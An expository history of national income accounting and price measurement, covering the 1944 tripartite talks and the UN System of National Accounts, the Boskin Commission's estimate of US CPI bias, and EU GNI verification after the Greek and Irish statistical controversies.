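Denison (1947), one of the Americans, gives the fullest record of the talks in *Report on Tripartite Discussions of National Income Measurement*. He writes that the participants agreed on most matters "partly through persuasion, partly through compromise". They first decided that the figures should be a set of accounts summarising transactions across the economy, rather than a single series tracking welfare. This made the other decisions easier, because anyone who disliked the treatment of an item could use the detailed tables to calculate a different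 total.

They decided the question that divided Kuznets and Gilbert by valuing government services at cost and deducting nothing for services to business. None of them thought such a deduction was feasible, and some doubted it was necessary or desirable. They valued soldiers' services at soldiers' pay, but recognised that any value was "essentially arbitrary" when men had no choice about serving.

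The Americans and Canadians gave way on other points. Like the British, they would now treat interest on the national debt as a transfer rather than a payment for a service, count taxes on company profits as part of national income, and include the rental value of owner-occupied homes. The group did not agree on how to treat interest paid by consumers, or on whether to separate government investment from day-to-day spending. Denison thought the American decision to keep counting interest on state and local debt was "indefensible", and by February 1946 the department had reversed it. The agreement was not binding, and Denison had to write it up from inadequate notes almost a year later.

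Stone was already drafting a more elaborate system for the League of Nations. A League subcommittee he led completed its report in 1947, after the League had closed, and the United Nations published it. The UN Statistical Commission first met that year and called for international standards. In 1953 it issued the first System of National Accounts (SNA), with six standard accounts and twelve tables, according to the United Nations' *Historic Versions of the System of National Accounts*. A light revision in 1960 reflected countries' experience with the system, and another in 1964 brought it closer to the International Monetary Fund's rules for recording foreign payments.

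### Why governments adopted it

Governments had new uses for the figures in economic policy. In Keynes's theory, a rise in public spending increases national output by more than the amount spent. The multiplier is the ratio of the increase in output to the increase in spending. Keynes used Kuznets's statistics to put the American multiplier at about 2.5. At that value, a government would need to spend an extra $40 billion to restore $100 billion of lost output. This calculation required accounts that showed consumption, investment and public spending separately. In the United States, the Employment Act of 1946 gave the government a legal role in steadying the economy, and GNP soon became the main tool for planning that work.

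American aid gave Europe another reason to adopt a common form of accounts. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) administered the Marshall Plan, and common accounts make it easier to compare the needs of many countries. Gilbert ran the OEEC's national accounts work from 1950 to 1961. In 1949 the OEEC had also set up a research unit in Cambridge under Stone, which trained statisticians from member countries and contributed to the 1953 SNA. Some European offices had therefore practised much of the method before the UN published it.

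These causes are hard to separate. Several governments had begun producing official estimates before the war, and might have moved towards similar accounts without aid. Countries also adopted the standards more loosely than the list of UN manuals suggests. Bos calls the post-war period "the era of the international guidelines", but adds that changes in what countries published did not follow the guidelines in any simple way.

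### The Soviet bloc's rival system

The Soviet Union and its allies used the Material Product System, which counted goods and the services that bring goods to their users, such as freight and trade. It left out most other services, including teaching, medicine, government and defence. In the bakery economy, the total under this system would be 100.

The distinction was older than communism. Adam Smith had counted people who made, moved or sold goods as productive, and classed soldiers, officials, professionals and domestic servants as unproductive. Western economists later dropped the idea, but Marx kept a version of it, and Soviet statisticians built their accounts around the doctrine that material production creates a nation's income. The system also suited central planners, who set targets for goods such as steel and grain and had to match each industry's output to the needs of the others.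 Switching to the SNA would have meant giving up the doctrine for a measure designed to help governments manage market economies.

The 1968 revision of the SNA was meant to bring the two systems closer together. It also added balance sheets, more emphasis on measuring output at constant prices, and input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. Because output was listed by industry, an analyst could in principle add up only the industries that Soviet accounts included. This made it easier to convert figures between the systems, but each bloc kept its own headline total.

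### A standard with its theory unsettled

Kuznets's objections persisted after the SNA was adopted. Economists returned to regrettable necessities in the early 1970s, when they asked whether spending to deal with pollution should count as output. In 1994 the economist J. R. Vernon still defended counting all war production as output, because it was necessary for "preserving the nation" (quoted in dkuehn, 2012, *J.R. Vernon on R. Higgs and WWII*). Later versions of the SNA treat weapons as investment, which is closer to what Kuznets proposed in 1945.

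Governments used the accounts anyway, partly because the designers claimed less for them. Once GNP was officially a summary of transactions, its failure to measure welfare was no longer evidence of a mistake, although politicians and newspapers still treated it as a measure of welfare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly narrowed its claim in 1945, when it stopped calling its index "cost of living".

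Control over the work also mattered. Gilbert's unit produced the American figures and supplied most of the people at the 1944 talks, as well as the OEEC's head of national accounts. George Jaszi, who had worked under Gilbert, then directed the American accounts for decades. He later counted helping to bring Kuznets's definition "down to earth" among his main contributions. Kuznets was the more distinguished economist and had produced the first official estimates, but after 1934 he worked outside the department and could only publish criticism.

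This history fits Porter's account of how numbers gain authority better than Chang's. Gilbert defended his rule largely because it left the statistician little to decide, and officials spread it through the institutions they ran. Something like the repeated correction Chang describes did take place within the accounts, where comparing separate estimates of income and spending exposed errors in both. But such comparisons could not settle what counts as production, because the SNA and the Soviet system could each balance perfectly even though only the SNA counted teaching as production.

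## Review commissions and the bias in the US consumer price index, 1961–2006

After the wartime reviews of 1943 and 1944, the American consumer price index had a new name but the same method. Two later groups of outside economists examined the index, and both concluded that it rose faster than the cost of living. George Stigler of the University of Chicago led the first, which reported in 1961 and attracted little attention outside the profession. Michael Boskin of Stanford University led the second, which reported in December 1996. His commission estimated that the index overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points, and this set off a fight over pensions.

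### Different instructions

The President's budget office set up Stigler's committee through a contract with the National Bureau of Economic Research, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Gordon, who sat on the second review, compares the two in *The Boskin Commission Report and its Aftermath*. Stigler's group had a substantial research budget and also covered producer and farm prices. It paid for new studies, including one by the economist Zvi Griliches on cars. Griliches used the hedonic method, which compares the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as a bigger engine. A statistician can then work out how much of a price rise reflects a better car. The committee wrote that virtually all economists would agree the index was biased upwards, but it gave no figure for the bias.

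Nobody had much reason to demand a correction to the index in 1961, because federal benefits and taxes were not tied to it. Social Security payments began rising automatically with consumer prices in 1975, and a 1981 law tied income tax brackets to them as well. By 1996, just under a third of federal spending rose automatically with prices, so any error in the index directly affected the budget.

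In January 1995 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate Finance Committee that the index overstated inflation by about a percentage point a year. That June the committee appointed Boskin, Gordon, Griliches, Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and Ellen Dulberger of IBM to investigate. The committee required a single best estimate of the bias but gave them money only for travel, so they had to rely on existing studies, many of them by a research unit that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had created on Stigler's advice. Unlike Stigler's group, which could study a few products closely without estimating the total bias, Boskin's had to estimate the bias in every part of the index, including parts that nobody had studied.

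### Three ways to average prices

Suppose a family spends $1 on red apples and $1 on green ones. The price of red apples then doubles, while the price of green apples stays the same. The measured increase in the cost of apples depends on the formula, and three are relevant here. In these formulas, *p*<sub>0</sub> is an item's old price, *p*<sub>t</sub> is its new price, and *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>t</sub> are its shares of spending at the two dates.

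Laspeyres index = Σ *s*<sub>0</sub> × (*p*<sub>t</sub> / *p*<sub>0</sub>)

log(geometric mean index) = Σ *s*<sub>0</sub> × log(*p*<sub>t</sub> / *p*<sub>0</sub>)

log(Törnqvist index) = Σ ½(*s*<sub>0</sub> + *s*<sub>t</sub>) × log(*p*<sub>t</sub> / *p*<sub>0</sub>)

The Laspeyres index is the fixed-list formula of the wartime index, written in terms of spending shares. For the apples, it is the ordinary average of 2 and 1, or 1.50. The family would need $3 instead of $2 to buy the same apples as before. But most families would switch partly to green apples, so they would need less than $3 to be as well off as before.

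The geometric mean gives √(2 × 1), or 1.41, which corresponds to a family that keeps spending equal amounts on the two varieties. With $2.83 the family would spend about $1.41 on each, and end up with 0.7 times as many red apples as before and 1.4 times as many green. The formula measures the cost of living exactly if people respond to a 1 percent rise in an item's relative price by cutting its relative quantity by 1 percent. That is plausible for apples but less so for drugs, since a patient who needs a particular one cannot switch as easily.

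The Törnqvist index uses what people actually bought at both dates, so no one has to guess how they respond to price changes. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) gives an example with beef and chicken. Both start at $1 a pound, and a family buys a pound of each. Beef then rises to $1.60, chicken falls to $0.80, and the family buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 of chicken. The Laspeyres index is 1.20, while a formula based only on the later purchases gives 1.03. Beef's share of spending has fallen from 50 to 44 percent, and averaging the old and new shares gives a Törnqvist index of 1.11 (the commission printed 1.10, from slightly different shares). Economists call such formulas superlative, because they closely approximate a cost-of-living index without requiring estimates of consumers' tastes. Their drawback is that they need data on current spending,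 which arrive late.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics averaged prices in two stages. At the lower level it combined individual prices into about 9,000 indexes, such as one for apples in Chicago. At the upper level it combined those indexes into the national figure. It used fixed weights at both levels, so it missed people switching between types of apple and from apples to other goods. The Törnqvist formula needs current spending data, which the Bureau didn't have at the lower level, so the geometric mean was the practical alternative there.

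The bureau had also made a mistake in how it applied Stigler's advice to choose shops and products by random sampling, which it began doing in 1978. As Winship (2024) explains in *Introducing the "More Accurate Consumer Price Index"*, the bureau knew how much people had spent on an item in the base period, but had to estimate the item's price in that period to work out the quantity bought. If the item was on sale when it entered the sample, the estimated price was too low and the quantity too high, so the index gave too much weight to the price rise when the sale ended. The commission put the effect at 0.24 percentage points a year.

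The error went unnoticed for about fifteen years. Greenlees, who ran the price index programme at the time, writes in *The BLS Response to the Boskin Commission Report* that the bureau's economist Marshall Reinsdorf noticed some food and energy indexes rising faster than the underlying average prices. Reinsdorf first attributed the gap to the spread of discount stores and later traced it to the formula. The bureau corrected the formula in stages in 1995 and 1996. The wartime committees had interviewed critics and inspected procedures, but finding a fault like this one took years of work on the bureau's own price records.

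### Where the 1.1 points came from

The commission added up four kinds of bias, each with a different type of evidence behind it.

| Source of bias | Basis of the estimate | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-level substitution | Gap between fixed-weight and Törnqvist indexes, 1988–95 | 0.15 |
| Lower-level substitution | 0.49 gap between formulas, less 0.24 already corrected | 0.25 |
| New outlets | 0.25 for food and fuel, applied to 40% of the index | 0.10 |
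| Quality change and new products | Weighted sum of 27 estimates | 0.60 |
| Total | | 1.10 |

The outlet figure concerns shoppers who move to cheaper stores. The bureau tracked prices within each shop, so if a family bought a video recorder from a superstore for $160 instead of paying a local dealer $200 for the same model, the index recorded no fall. In effect, the bureau treated the $40 difference as the value of the dealer's better service. The commission replied that superstores would not be gaining customers so fast if most people valued the service that highly.

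More than half the total came from quality change and new products, where the commission had to guess the most. It divided the index into 27 categories, estimated a yearly bias for each, multiplied each estimate by the category's weight and added up the results. The table shows six of the categories.

| Category | Weight (%) | Bias (points a year) | Contribution (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
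| Appliances and electronics | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| Doctors and other medical professionals | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Shelter | 28.3 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Hospitals | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Clothing | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Car repairs, insurance and similar costs | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |

The commission thought the official weight for appliances and electronics, 0.8 percent, was too low, so it used a larger one from the national accounts. The 27 products sum to about 0.65 with the larger weight and about 0.58 with the official one. The commission printed 0.612. The choice of weight for this one category therefore makes a small difference to the result, about 0.07.

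Some of the 27 estimates rested on detailed research. For clothing, Gordon had compared thousands of identical items across Sears catalogues and found that the official index rose 1.92 points a year faster than the catalogue prices between 1985 and 1993. The commission lowered this to 1.0 to be cautious. For medicine, it used studies of heart attacks and cataracts. The prices of the inputs to heart attack treatment rose 3.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1994, while an index that also allowed for patients' longer lives fell 1.1 percent a year, a gap of 4.4 points. The commission used an estimate of 3.0 points for all doctors' and hospital services.

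The commission had little evidence for other categories. No research existed on furniture and furnishings, so the members assumed that these had improved by about 10 percent in thirty years, partly because fabrics now resisted stains. They estimated a bias of 0.25 points for petrol because card readers on the pumps were convenient. For toys and sports equipment they chose 2.0 points, because they reasoned that some toys had improved as fast as computers while others, such as stuffed animals, had not changed. They set the bias at zero for eight categories.

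The commission gave a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 points. The members set the range by judgement, without a statistical formula. They extended it further above their central estimate than below it because they thought they had probably missed more improvements than they had wrongly counted.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bias of 1.1 points would add $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006 and $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008, compared with indexing that subtracted the bias. The cost compounds because each year's excess carries over into the next year's payments. For a bias of exactly one point, the office estimated that the 2006 deficit would be $135 billion larger: $64 billion from extra benefits, $45 billion from lost tax revenue and $26 billion from interest. Most newspaper readers encountered the commission's work as a claim about the budget, although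 nearly all of its report was about measurement.

### Disputes over the estimate

Few economists objected to the commission's estimates of substitution bias. GAO's *Update of Boskin Commission's Estimate of Bias* (2000) records that the bureau accepted the estimate for upper-level substitution but thought those for lower-level substitution and outlets might be too high. The bureau was much more sceptical of the estimate for quality, saying that the commission had sparse evidence and no well-defined method.

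Critics complained in particular that the members had extended findings from a few products to many others. Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues (1998), in *Consumer Prices, the Consumer Price Index, and the Cost of Living*, answered that assuming zero bias wherever nobody had looked is just as subjective. Zero is indeed a guess, but researchers tend to study products they suspect of improving quickly, as the members acknowledged, so the studied products may be a poor guide to the rest. The economists Matthew Shapiro and David Wilcox had used research on particular products but assumed no bias elsewhere, and they estimated 0.35 points rather than the members' 0.6. Much of the estimate therefore depended on what one assumed about products nobody had studied.

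Katharine Abraham, who headed the bureau, argued that the commission had paid too little attention to goods and services that got worse. The commissioners had considered some examples, including health plans that restricted access to doctors. They replied that few patients would give up modern surgery to get back the easier access of earlier decades. This is a fair answer for medicine, where the gains were large, but it doesn't show that small declines elsewhere were negligible. During the war, unrecorded declines in quality had been the main reason reviewers thought the index was too low.

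Another complaint was that the bureau already adjusted for quality. When a shop stops selling an item, the bureau usually substitutes a similar one, assumes that its price has moved in line with others in its category, and attributes the rest of the price difference to quality. Two of its economists, Brent Moulton and Karin Moses, calculated that its adjustments together lowered the index by 1.76 points a year. The commissioners pointed out that 1.65 of those points came from routine substitutions, such as one size of yogurt for another, and that the figure dropped to 0.3 without the most extreme pairs. They had also compared outside evidence with the published index, which already included any adjustments, so for most categories they were not double-counting.

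Two of the commission's five members were judging their own research. Gordon's price indexes supplied much of the evidence on appliances, cars and clothing, and Griliches had co-written studies of drug prices that the commission used. Both had concluded before the Senate appointed them that official indexes overstated price increases. The commission's substitution estimates, however, came largely from the bureau's staff. Gordon also reports that a panel of prominent economists, none of them commission members, reached much the same conclusions in a draft he read. That agreement offers some reassurance, but anyone reviewing quality change in the 1990s had to rely on the same few studies.

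The bureau's most practical objection was that it could not produce the estimates routinely each month. Its staff needed rules they could apply mechanically, and nobody could tell them "what's new in surgery this month". The commissioners had some sympathy and proposed a second, annual index, which the bureau would keep revising as research came in. Historians and economists would have found this useful, but pension offices would still have needed a final figure.

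Some economists thought the estimate of 1.1 points a year was too low. Jerry Hausman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that people gain more from a new product than the fall in its price, because many would have paid far more for it. Economists call this extra benefit consumer surplus. The bureau did not include mobile phones in the index until 1998, when they had about 55 million American subscribers. Hausman later estimated that leaving out the benefits of mobile phones had made the telephone part of the index rise between 0.8 and 1.9 points a year too fast.

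The deepest disagreement was about what a pension should protect. Medical care accounted for about a third of the quality bias, and part of the improvement in care was longer life. The economist James Tobin objected to reducing cash benefits to reflect this improvement, because retired people must still "come home from the hospital and buy groceries". The commissioners answered that a longer life is a gain in living standards. They were right on a strict cost-of-living definition, but that definition implies that pensions should grow more slowly when medical care helps pensioners live longer. Gordon later wrote that the commission had seemed to recommend such a link by implication, but that none of its members intended it or would endorse it.

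### Congress rejects a correction

The commission told Congress that it could subtract some or all of the bias from the published index if it wanted benefits to match the cost of living. People called this "CPI minus X". If the index rose 3 percent and X was 1.1, a monthly pension of $1,000 would go up by $19 instead of $30. After twelve years at those rates, a pension that followed the full index would be about 14 percent larger than one that followed CPI minus X.

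Some senators and representatives were sympathetic to the correction at first, but AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, sent its staff to Congress to argue against it. The budget deficit, which had peaked at an annual rate of $281 billion in 1992, fell to $78 billion by the end of 1996 and had almost vanished by the summer of 1997. Gordon thinks this was perhaps the decisive reason the correction failed. If so, the politicians who had wanted it were mainly interested in the savings. The commissioners argued in 1998 that Congress should act for the sake of accuracy "even if the budget was in surplus", but Congress did not.

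Besides the lobbying, there was a good reason for caution. A fixed X would have written a rough estimate into law, and most of that estimate rested on the disputed figure for quality. Congress would also have had to change X, and reopen the argument about method, every time the bureau improved the index.

### What the bureau changed

The bureau meanwhile adopted several of the commission's technical proposals. It had been preparing to use geometric means in 1995, before the commission existed. In April 1997 it began publishing an experimental index that used them, with figures going back to December 1990. It reviewed the research on how consumers respond to prices and took advice from outside experts. In April 1998 it announced that the official index would change in January 1999, giving users nine months' notice.

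The new formula covered categories that made up about 61 percent of consumer spending. The bureau kept the old one for rent, electricity, doctors' services and other things that people cannot easily replace with alternatives. It expected the change to slow the index's growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Pension increases shrank accordingly, without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers accepted the change, though they had been unwilling to subtract a number from the index directly.

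Other changes were smaller or already under way. From 1997 the bureau priced whole hospital treatments instead of items such as room charges. It began using hedonic methods for personal computers in 1998 and televisions in 1999, though these goods had too little weight to affect the total much. As the commission had advised, it also started counting the cost of legally required pollution controls on cars as a price increase, which can only raise the index.

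Stigler's committee had suggested updating the more volatile spending weights every five years, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics still updated the weights about once a decade, and in 1996 it was using weights from 1982–84. The bureau estimated that updating the weights alone would cost about $3.1 million, compared with $66 million for the full revision of the index in 1998. From 2002 it updated them every two years. Its own simulations had found that more frequent updates had little effect on measured inflation, but Greenlees says that public criticism made the old practice hard to defend and the money easier to get.

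In 2002 the bureau introduced the chained CPI, a separate index that uses a superlative formula, the Törnqvist, instead of putting such a formula into the main index. It was the first official index of its kind in the world. Simulations had suggested that it would rise about 0.15 points a year more slowly than the main index, but the gap was nearly 0.8 points in 2000, when energy prices moved sharply, and about 0.3 in each of the next four years. Because the chained index needs later revisions, the bureau offered it alongside the existing indexes and let users choose.

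In the 2017 tax law, Congress tied income tax brackets to the chained index, starting with the 2018 tax year. Brackets now rise more slowly than they would have under the previous index, so more income falls into the higher ones. Social Security benefits still follow the older CPI-W. The federal government uses a lower measure of inflation when it collects income tax than when it pays pensions, and it is hard to find a statistical reason for the difference.

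### The 2002 panel and the aim of the index

All the estimates of bias were based on the assumption that the index should measure the cost of living. The commission made this its first recommendation, and Abraham told Congress in January 1997 that it "seems basically right to me". Statistical offices in Britain and Australia rejected this aim for their own indexes.

The bureau also organised and partly funded a panel at the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine the question in more depth. Charles Schultze, a former White House economic adviser, chaired it, and Griliches was a member until his death. The panel reported in 2002 without agreeing on what the index should measure. Some members accepted the cost-of-living standard, while others preferred to measure the changing price of a fixed set of goods. According to Greenlees, the panel was also cautious about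 extending hedonic methods quickly. Members disagreed about whether the index should, in principle, include consumer surplus from new products, but agreed that it was too early to include it.

The split means that part of the 1.1 points reflects a difference between two definitions of the index, although the commission had presented the whole total as error. Someone who wants the price of a fixed set of goods has no reason to call the 0.40 points for substitution an error, because such an index is supposed to ignore consumers' switching between goods. Better products would still be a problem, since a statistician must compare like with like, but longer life and consumer surplus would largely drop out.

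### Later estimates of the bias

In 1999 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked GAO how much bias was left. GAO sent the commission's former members a questionnaire, and the four who were able to answer put the remaining bias at between 0.73 and 0.9 points. GAO did not test these figures or the commission's original estimate of 1.1, so its report shows only what those four members thought three years after that estimate. Gordon expected the bias to fall to about 0.65 points starting in 2002, once the bureau had made the changes it had already announced.

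Lebow and Rudd (2003) surveyed the evidence again in *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index* and put the bias at about 0.9 points a year, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.4. After seven years of corrections, the central estimate was only 0.2 points lower than the commission's, which was still within the interval. They credited the bureau's improvements with reducing the bias, but also found that substitution bias had increased sharply since the mid-1990s and identified a previously unmeasured error in the weights.

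They estimated that only 0.05 points of lower-level substitution bias remained, and Moulton kept that number when he updated their work in 2018. Winship disputes it, arguing that the standard comparisons of formulas understate substitution bias because averages taken over small samples of prices introduce an upward error of their own. He also shows how these small yearly differences add up. Between 1973 and 2023, the average hourly wage of production and other non-supervisory workers rose after inflation by 2 percent using the main consumer price index, 30 percent using the price index in the national accounts, and 61.5 percent using an index that Winship corrected for the biases he accepts.

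### What was settled

The choice of index formula came closest to a scientific settlement. Economists who estimated consumer demand directly found an upper-level bias of 0.2 to 0.25 points, similar to the bias found by comparing index formulas. Regnault found similar agreement among his air thermometers. Most economists already accepted the reasoning, the data existed, and the bureau could write a rule for its staff.

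For quality, there was no second method to check the commission's estimate of 0.6 points against, only more studies of single products. The bureau improved its treatment of televisions, computers and hospitals where it could, and otherwise kept an index that many economists believed was too high. Pensioners had no reason to complain about an error in their favour. Unions had attacked the index in 1944 because they thought it was too low, but the 1996 complaint that it paid people too much came from outsiders. The index's stability may therefore have come partly from who gained by the error, and not just from confidence in the method.

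A division of responsibility did last. The bureau decided how to calculate the index and announced large changes in advance. Congress decided which index to use for taxes and benefits. Outside economists could criticise both decisions but could not insert their own estimate into the formula.

Everyone also accepted that corrections apply only to the future. Before 1985, the pension index counted house prices and mortgage interest as part of the cost of living. This pushed it above a consistently calculated index, by as much as 6.5 percent in 1982. The bureau changed the method but did not revise the earlier figures. The Treasury estimated that the fault had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996 through Social Security alone, much of it in interest. The Boskin Commission cited this figure as a reason to fix errors quickly, but added that "nobody would suggest retroactively undoing"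 the overpayments.

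## National accounts with money and penalties attached, 1993–2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its consumer price index only for the future, but when an EU country revises its national income figures for past years, the EU recalculates what the country should have paid into the common budget and collects or refunds the difference. In 2014 such revisions led to adjustments of almost €10 billion, according to *GNI-based payments to EU budget*, the European Court of Auditors' summary of its own report. Britain owed an extra €2.1 billion, which added 21 percent to what it had budgeted. David Cameron, the prime minister, refused to pay by the December deadline. EU finance ministers then changed the rules so that countries could pay later, and Britain paid in 2015.

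Every EU member pays the same percentage of its gross national income (GNI) into the EU budget, 0.84 percent in 2021. GNI is GDP plus the income that residents earn abroad, minus the income that foreigners earn in the country. In 2024 these payments came to €90.4 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors. That was 36 percent of the EU's revenue, or 51 percent excluding borrowed money. The Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993, gave the national accounts a second legal use by limiting deficits and debts as shares of GDP.

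These two uses give governments opposite incentives. Suppose two countries with incomes of 600 and 400 must raise 10 between them. Each pays 1 percent, so they pay 6 and 4. If the second country reports an income of only 350, the rate rises to about 1.05 percent, and they pay 6.3 and 3.7. Understating income saves the second country money at the first's expense. But a smaller economy also makes the same deficit larger as a share of GDP, so a government near the deficit limit has a reason to overstate income instead. These opposing incentives give some protection against misreporting the size of the economy, but they don't stop a government from misreporting its deficit.

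### Turning a recommendation into law

The 1993 edition of the SNA appeared as the former Soviet bloc was giving up its rival accounts, and according to the United Nations it was more consistent with other statistical standards than earlier editions. The UN only recommends the SNA, but the EU turned the 1993 edition into binding law as the European System of Accounts 1995 (ESA 95). It did the same with the 2008 SNA, and members began using the result, ESA 2010, in 2014. *Regulation (EU) 2019/516 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines GNI by ESA 2010 and requires members to present GDP calculated in three ways, from production, spending and income.

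The 2008 SNA made two changes that later mattered in Ireland. It treated research and development as investment, so patents became part of a country's capital. It also recorded trade by ownership. If an Irish firm hires a Chinese factory to make its goods and sells them in America, the sale counts as an Irish export even though the goods never pass through Ireland.

Governments still calculate GNI under ESA 95 for budget years up to 2013, according to Eurostat's *Verification of GNI for own resource purposes* (2023), while Eurostat's public database uses ESA 2010 for the same years. Keeping the old standard avoids reopening old bills whenever the definitions change, but a country's payment can then be based on a different GNI figure from the one economists use.

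### How Eurostat checks a country's income

Before 1 October each year, every EU government sends Eurostat its GNI figures and a report explaining any revisions. It must also keep an inventory that describes the sources and methods behind the figures and shows how each adjustment contributes to the final total. Governments must update the inventory within 12 months of any major change of method, and at least every five years.

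Eurostat reviews the inventories in cycles of four to five years. It first rates the risks in each country, then checks each inventory against a standard questionnaire and compares how countries handle the most difficult items. Its staff also visit national statistical offices and invite experts from other member states to join them. On some visits they trace a few figures back to the original data to check whether the office does what its inventory describes.

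A visit produces a list of action points, such as correcting an error or filling a gap in the inventory, each with a deadline. If a country misses a deadline, the European Commission can place a reservation, a formal notice that it does not yet accept part of the calculation. Governments can normally revise GNI for budget purposes for only four years. The figure for 2018, for example, became final on 30 November 2022 unless a reservation kept it open. A country that pays late after a reservation may owe interest.

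Eurostat's *Note on GNI reservations* (2021) exempts a fault from reservation if the country proves with numbers that the fault amounts to less than 0.1 percent of its GNI. Germany paid €29.6 billion in 2021, so a fault at the threshold would change its payment by about €30 million a year.

The cycle that ended in 2019 left about 300 reservations, and the one before it more than 400. Governments therefore paid into the budget for years on the basis of figures that the European Commission had formally questioned. They could tolerate this because most objections concerned a particular item, came with a deadline and could still change what they owed.

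The auditors thought Eurostat had identified the main risks but had not followed its own ratings. It checked only three of the seven high-risk countries early in the 2016–2019 cycle, and it spent time on many items that hardly affected GNI. Eurostat completed the next cycle on time in 2024, but some governments still answered reservations late.

### Greece and the deficit figures

Since 1989, the EU had required member states to submit inventories of the sources and methods behind the figures used to set their budget contributions. Eurostat had weaker powers over deficit figures. It could question a government's methods, but it could not inspect the accounts of the ministries, hospitals and local authorities that supplied the data. In 2005, after Greece admitted understating earlier deficits, the European Commission asked for stronger powers, but member governments refused.

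In spring 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for that year. A new government took office in October and raised the figure to 12.5 percent. Eurostat published a figure of 13.6 percent in April 2010 but expressed a reservation about it, then published 15.4 percent without reservation that November. By then Greece had lost access to affordable credit and was relying on emergency loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund.

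Not all of the increase came from false reporting. The first figure was a forecast for a year that had barely begun, and tax revenue then fell far short. Some of the last increase came from moving loss-making public enterprises into the government's accounts. The revisions to the 2008 figure are better evidence of bad measurement, because that year had already ended when Eurostat accepted a deficit of 5.0 percent in April 2009. The new government raised the figure to 7.7 percent in October, and by November 2010 it was 9.4 percent.

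In January 2010 a European Commission report found that Greek deficit data were unreliable because of poor statistical methods and political pressure on the people who compiled them. It also noted that Eurostat had already placed reservations on the data five times since 2004. Those warnings had little effect, probably because they cost Greece nothing. They were only notes in press releases, whereas a reservation on GNI leaves a country's contribution to the EU budget open to revision.

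In July 2010, EU governments gave Eurostat the power to examine the accounts of public bodies at every level of government when it suspected a serious problem. They had refused to do so five years earlier. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for euro countries that misreport their deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. The EU fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 over health spending in Valencia, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over accounts in Salzburg.

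The new figures remained disputed inside Greece. Andreas Georgiou, who took over the statistical office in August 2010, had produced the deficit figure of 15.4 percent. Eurostat accepted his data without reservation, but Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit to justify austerity. The courts eventually cleared him of that charge, but in 2017 they convicted him of breach of duty because he had not put the figure to a vote of the office's board. Outside Greece, the figure was settled and lenders acted on it, while many Greeks blamed it for their pay cuts and still saw the method as open to challenge.

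### Ireland follows the rules

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that the economy had grown by about 26 percent in 2015, though jobs and wages had not grown at anything like that rate. The economist Paul Krugman called the figure "leprechaun economics". A few large multinationals had caused the jump by moving assets, mainly intellectual property, to their Irish companies.

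In a simplified example, an American group moves its patents to an Irish subsidiary that has no staff. The subsidiary pays a Chinese factory 10 to make a product and sells it abroad for 30. The patents lose 12 in value during the year, which leaves a profit of 8 for the American owners.

| Measure | Calculation | Added to the Irish total |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 30 − 10 | 20 |
| GNI | 20 − 8 owed to foreign owners | 12 |
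| GNI without the patents' depreciation | 12 − 12 | 0 |

GNI excludes income that belongs to foreigners, but this removes only part of the effect. Accountants deduct depreciation when they calculate profit, whereas GNI includes it. The 12 that replaces the patents' lost value therefore stays in Irish income, although nobody in Ireland receives it. Ireland reported that its GNI rose by 24 percent in 2015, or €39 billion. At the 2021 rate, that much extra income costs a country about €330 million a year in EU contributions.

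The European Court of Auditors judged the Irish data reliable. It was more critical of Eurostat, which had been slow to deal with relocating multinationals even though the accounting problem was already several years old. Eurostat eventually placed a reservation on the issue but left out the years before 2018, so some countries may have paid the wrong amount for that period.

Ireland's remedy was to publish an additional indicator, modified GNI, which a review group chaired by Philip Lane, the governor of the central bank, had recommended. The statistical office first published it in 2017. It excludes depreciation on foreign-owned intellectual property and on leased aircraft, as well as the retained profits of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland. For 2016, modified GNI was €189 billion and GDP was €276 billion. Government debt was 106 percent of modified GNI, compared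 with 73 percent of GDP.

The EU still measures debt against GDP for its debt limit and bases contributions on ordinary GNI. Ireland therefore uses one set of figures for its legal obligations and another to understand its economy, much as the United States publishes a chained price index alongside the one used to adjust pensions. Inspectors with stronger powers might have found the missing Greek deficits sooner, but they could not have helped in Ireland, where the statisticians had applied the definitions correctly.

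### How the 2025 SNA came about

New definitions have to come from the UN, because the European accounts follow its System of National Accounts (SNA). In 2020 the UN Statistical Commission, through which national statistical offices agree on standards, asked for a plan to revise the 2008 edition by 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Updating the System of National Accounts (SNA)*. The request went to the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (ISWGNA), a joint committee of the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU.

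The group started from a research agenda, a list of questions that the 2008 edition had left open, and chose the first issues in July 2020. It then set up task teams on subjects such as digitalisation, globalisation and Islamic finance. The teams wrote guidance notes, each examining a problem and recommending a solution. Statisticians, policymakers, academics and companies could comment online on the notes, which numbered 65 according to the ISWGNA.

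The UN Statistics Division's *Towards the 2025 SNA* describes the next step, country testing, as a new feature of the procedure. Some countries tried to calculate the proposed figures from their own data before the rules became final. But the tests covered only nine guidance notes and ended in early 2023, according to Singh (2025). Some of the other notes may not have needed testing, but nine out of 65 is a small share for a manual that every country is supposed to apply.

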